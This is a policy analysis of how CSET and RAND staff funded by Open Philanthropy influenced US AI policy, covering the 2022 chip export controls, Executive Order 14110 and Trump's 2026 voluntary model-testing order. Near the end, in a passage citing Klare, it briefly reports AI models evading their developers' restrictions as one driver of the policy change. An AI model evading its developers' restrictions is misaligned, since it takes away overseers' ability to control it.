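### Rules that favour large firms

Lazzaro's critics feared that the network would spare big technology companies from regulation, while Cruz thought it would produce regulation that only big companies could afford. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, quoted by the Washington Examiner, he accused large AI companies of "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" through fellows in government. The economic reasoning is sound, though incomplete. Safety tests and reports have fixed costs, which a company with thousands of employees can absorb more easily than a start-up.

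But the order's reporting rules applied to developers of the most powerful models, mostly large companies or firms backed by them, so a start-up with a modest model had little to report. Large firms also had more direct ways to influence policy. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures, over four times what Open Philanthropy gave RAND for technology policy the next year.

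Some critics on the right accuse the network of pushing for strict AI rules. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* describes a "pipeline" of effective altruists into the administration. Its main evidence is a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group it links to Open Philanthropy. The bill would have let a new agency seize model weights or halt the development of frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had more to lose from such a law than almost anyone, so critics can't easily use the same evidence to argue both that the network wanted strict rules and that it wanted to protect Anthropic's profits.

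### Disclosure

Much of what critics complain about is disclosed on the organisations' own websites. Open Philanthropy publishes the size and purpose of its grants and sometimes its doubts about them. CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by how much they have given, and Open Philanthropy is the only one in the top band of $10 million or more. Google.org and the Musk Foundation are in the next band, and Microsoft, Scale AI and Nvidia have given smaller amounts. CSET staff must report outside interests that overlap with their work, and managers may take them off a project or add a disclosure to a report.

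RAND's *Research Integrity* describes a similar system, with mandatory disclosure of conflicts and the source of funding named in published research. A standard notice in RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* adds that findings do not necessarily reflect the preferences of clients, donors or supporters. But RAND also acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics, so a funder can decide which questions get studied without influencing the conclusions.

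These policies have gaps where the objection matters most. CSET keeps its register of interests internal. RAND promises to name the funders of its published research, but draft text for an executive order may never be published. Open Philanthropy's gifts to be spent at Matheny's discretion are harder to trace, because the grant pages describe broad uses without listing the studies or staff the money supported. But that discretion also means Open Philanthropy gave up direct control over the topics.

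Disclosure achieves little when the facts are scattered, as a VentureBeat reporter found. Only after publishing a story on a RAND report about protecting AI models from theft did she learn that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the report and that its authors had ties to effective altruism. Nevo told her that his centre had not been directly involved in the executive order and had not known about it, and that Politico had made ordinary research sound like a conspiracy. He may well be right, but readers of her first story had no way to judge. RAND could easily add a line to each policy document naming the donors behind it.

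### Whether the objection applies to other networks

Buchanan pointed out to the Washington Examiner that the Trump administration has also hired AI experts under the IPA. The administration has also drawn on a different set of wealthy people. Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has criticised the influence of investors in the administration. Objections to Moskovitz's indirect influence should apply at least as strongly to an investor in the White House.

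Section 208 covers an investor who takes a government post, but not a donor like Moskovitz, who holds none. The investor's conflict of interest is more direct, but the public can at least hold him to a legal rule.

Most of the critics have shown little interest in a general rule that would apply to any network. Cruz named Moskovitz in his letters to agencies. In 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* reported a complaint that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to the company. Some had, but most of the senior staff had not. The fellows also worked for Republicans, including Rounds and Young. The House Science Committee's leaders came closest to a general rule when they asked NIST to judge all applicants for its research money by the same scientific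 standards.

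## What the chip export controls and the 2023 executive order show

Arguments about these hires usually focus on two policies, the October 2022 chip export controls and Executive Order 14110. Both critics and admirers tend to assume that the think tanks shaped both. Judging that requires knowing whether the ideas came from the think tanks, whether the government would have acted without these hires, and whether the policies outlasted the hires' time in government.

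### Khan's plan and the October 2022 rule

In January 2021, the month Biden took office, CSET published Saif Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a plan for keeping China dependent on imported chips. Khan (2021) noted that the United States and a few allies make nearly all the advanced machines, materials and software that a modern chip factory needs. If they refused to sell the best of these to Chinese factories, he argued, China would have to keep buying its most advanced chips abroad. The sellers could then decide who got the chips and for what purpose.

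Chipmakers label each generation of chips with a size in nanometres, with smaller sizes for newer generations. Khan thought a ban on tools for making chips of 16 nanometres and below would work well in the medium to long term and cost the toolmakers little. He projected the Chinese market for these tools at $1.1 billion in 2021, compared with $7.5 billion for tools for 28 nanometres and below. The government later set its threshold at 14 to 16 nanometres, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

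The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), resembles Khan's plan on chipmaking tools but not on chip sales.

| Issue | Khan's advice, January 2021 | The rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced Chinese chip factories | Refuse licences by default | Refuses licences by default |
| Factories in China with US or allied owners | Exempt existing ones, on conditions | Reviews applications case by case |
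| Chips made abroad with US technology | Claim US authority over them, but sparingly | Claims US authority over advanced chips bound for China |
| Foreign engineers working with controlled technology at US firms | Keep restrictions light | Exempts them from the new chip licences |
| Advanced chips for ordinary Chinese companies | Broadly permit sales | Refuses licences by default |
| Allies | Act together | The United States acts alone |
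| Chinese use of chips through cloud services | Vet large purchases | No restriction |

The rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if every product involved was foreign. Khan had wanted to restrict technical data instead, to stop foreign firms from repairing Chinese chipmaking machines. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations and added limits on supplies for Chinese supercomputers. Khan had wanted to cut off supercomputing centres too.

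The largest difference concerns civilian buyers. Khan warned that broad limits on chip sales could "severely and irreparably harm" the US semiconductor industry, because private Chinese customers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips. The 2022 rule was narrower than he feared, covering only the most advanced chips, but it made no general exception for peaceful commercial use. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that the decision not to sell China AI chips at all was one of the biggest surprises.

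Khan's brief did propose something milder for AI chips. He suggested recording who bought the leading chips and cutting off buyers who used them for military purposes or developed AI so unsafely that rivals might lower their own standards. He acknowledged that the United States could do this alone by claiming authority over chips made abroad with American tools.

Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had also co-authored CSET reports urging tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, according to The Wire China. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled telling policymakers in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article to worry less about data and more about computing power. If computing power decides who leads in AI, it makes little sense to let any large Chinese company buy the best chips. The 2022 rule seems closer to this reasoning than to Khan's advice on civilian sales, though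 Buchanan and Khan both helped bring it about.

### Who got the controls adopted

Buchanan credits a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021: Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. He says that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, listened to them when most of Washington was occupied with COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Even so, the agencies did not agree until 2022. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but the government was dealing with practice.

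He distinguishes the export controls from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. He takes no credit for the law and gives much of the credit to Chhabra and Khan. He saw it as a supply-chain policy that people could support without expecting AI to become very powerful. He makes a similar point about the controls, which the government justified by the use of chips in nuclear weapons research and code-breaking. But he admits that his own group cared about the controls because of AI.

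Buchanan is describing his own success, so his account needs support from other sources. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, and several named Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. He brought together the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A former Commerce official said the White House team had stretched existing law as far as it would go.

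The chip export controls had precedents in the first Trump administration. In 2019 it restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei, but this had little effect because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 it closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology. It also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Khan cited the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's compliance with the Huawei rule as proof that this kind of control worked.

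Advice also came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, which recommended chip controls in 2021. McGuire had led research there. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside voices on the subject. Republicans in Congress welcomed the 2022 rule and asked for more controls.

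The policy of restricting chip exports to China predates Sullivan's speech of 16 September 2022, which is often treated as its start. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and officials told Nvidia in August that it needed licences to sell its two best AI chips there. The speech does show how strongly Sullivan backed the policy. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies and called for "as large of a lead as possible". He cited that year's controls on Russia as evidence that such measures could weaken an adversary. According to The Wire China, the Russia controls themselves grew out of the China plan, after Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why they shouldn't do the same to Russia.

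Without the CSET group, the government would probably still have tightened controls on chipmaking tools. Trump had begun doing so, both parties approved, and China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 added urgency. A near-total ban on selling advanced AI chips to China that autumn seems less likely without the group. Biden wanted narrow controls, Nvidia had a lot to lose, and ChatGPT was still almost two months away. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one the department was about to ban, but the White House and the other agencies overruled it.

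But the early start achieved less than it might have. The 2022 rule covered powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made versions for China with slower links, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally until the government closed the gap in October 2023. The new rule dropped the link-speed test and added one for a chip's computing power relative to its area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he wished they had used that measure in 2022. The main argument for hiring these specialists was that they understood the technology, but they still left a gap that a manufacturer could exploit.

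### Alstott's testimony and the executive order

Jeff Alstott, by then at RAND, made six recommendations on AI and biosecurity in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Ted Cruz claimed in his letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, that Executive Order 14110 adopted all six. Section 4 of the order (White House, 2023) covers most of the same subjects but is weaker than Alstott's list throughout.

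| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of huge computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them to train powerful models | Owners must report each cluster's location and power. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers training large models. No security standard for clusters | Partial |
| Developers must protect their most powerful models from theft, perhaps starting at 10^26 computing operations | Developers must report how they protect models above the same threshold | Partial |
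| Independent assessors examine powerful models during development and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers must report the results of safety tests. Agencies write guidelines and build testing tools, but cannot hold a model back | Weak |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent | None |
| Suppliers of synthetic genes, and of the machines that make them, must know their customers | The government encourages customer screening. Researchers with federal life-science funding must use suppliers that follow its framework | Partial |
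| Suppliers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers sequence screening but sets no length | Partial |

Cruz was wrong about the safe harbour and overstated the other five. Alstott wanted the government to impose duties, but the order mostly asked for information or encouraged good practice. This may be partly because the order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand reports from companies, and a licensing system for AI models would probably have needed a new law.

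Alstott's testimony and the order match most closely on the threshold of 10^26 operations used to train a model. Alstott said this was several times more than any existing system had used. The order adopted the same figure until the Commerce Department could set its own. It also added a lower threshold of 10^23, which his testimony did not mention, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The shared figure suggests that Alstott and the drafters drew on the same discussions.

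The match between Alstott's testimony and the order doesn't show who thought of the number. When the government adopts a proposal that an outsider has already published, the timing is some evidence of influence, but not if the outsider was already advising the drafters. Politico reported, according to Cruz, that RAND staff supplied written drafts for section 4. Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, so he could have been repeating in public what RAND had already sent to the White House. He could equally have been recommending ideas that he had learned the drafters were considering.

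Several of the ideas were also older. Alstott wrote that his testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny. The 2023 order's rules on foreign cloud customers extended an order Trump issued on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, and Khan proposed vetting large cloud purchases that month. The 2023 order also told officials to draw on existing government guidance for gene synthesis. The witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) shows how small this circle was, with only Alstott, Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of CSIS appearing.

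Biden would very likely have signed some AI order without RAND. By late 2023 AI was a major public issue, and much of the order covered subjects such as workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection and immigration, which were not RAND's reported focus. RAND's influence is more plausible in the technical details of section 4, especially the computing threshold and the attention to biological weapons.

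### What survived the change of president

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The chip controls lasted longer than the executive order. Biden's officials extended them in 2023 and again in December 2024, when they restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and more foreign-made chipmaking tools. In January 2025 they added the "AI diffusion" framework, which governed sales of AI chips worldwide. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security under Trump announced that it would rescind the framework and told staff not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The announcement did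 not repeal the controls of October 2022.

Trump did allow more chip sales to China. In August 2025 his administration lifted its own ban on Nvidia's H20 and a similar chip from AMD, in return for a promised 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 it also switched from refusing sales by default to reviewing them case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200, from the same family as the H100 that Biden's officials had blocked. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including enough supply for American buyers and independent testing in the United States. Sellers must also confirm that no banned organisation will use the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Chinese importers must screen their own customers, including those who rent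 computing power, much as Khan had suggested for cloud companies five years earlier.

Other export controls became stricter or stayed in force. In August 2025 the government announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send chipmaking equipment to their own factories in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that in May 2026 the government confirmed a 2023 requirement that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents get licences for advanced chips wherever they operate.

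Political support probably mattered more than legal form. Regulations are usually harder to undo than executive orders, but the diffusion framework was also a regulation, and one announcement was enough to stop its enforcement. The controls on chipmaking tools, which Trump had started and both parties wanted, have held up best. Trump relaxed the near-total ban on AI chips, which is the control hardest to explain without Biden's specialists. Trump's case-by-case reviews are in some ways closer to Khan's 2021 advice on civilian sales than Biden's rule was. By 2025, Khan had become less willing to allow such sales. He told The Wire China that unlimited exports of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

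The controls also outlasted the office that designed them. The Trump administration closed the NSC's technology directorate in 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. The purpose of the controls changed too. That May the government restricted chip-design software in retaliation for China's limits on rare earth exports, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume some sales. Khan had advised against using export controls for purely economic ends, but suggested offering to relax them in negotiations over China's chip subsidies.

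### Trump's own order on testing models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back government testing of advanced AI, but made it voluntary. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to need special handling. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days' access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

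Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Trump issued it after revoking Biden's order and dismissing most of the officials who worked on such questions, which suggests that governments will want to examine powerful models no matter who advises them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the change to models evading their developers' restrictions, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software.

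But the people and companies from the earlier debate were still involved. Anthropic, where Chhabra had gone to lead national security policy, built the model that caused much of the alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST test their major models before release, which gave the government something to build on. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, which gives other developers a reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

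The June order is also much narrower than Biden's. It concerns cyber abilities and omits the computing threshold, the reports on large clusters and the screening of synthetic genes, which were the parts of Executive Order 14110 closest to Alstott's testimony. Alarming new models may be enough to make a government want early access, but what it measures and which dangers it looks for seem to depend much more on who is advising it.
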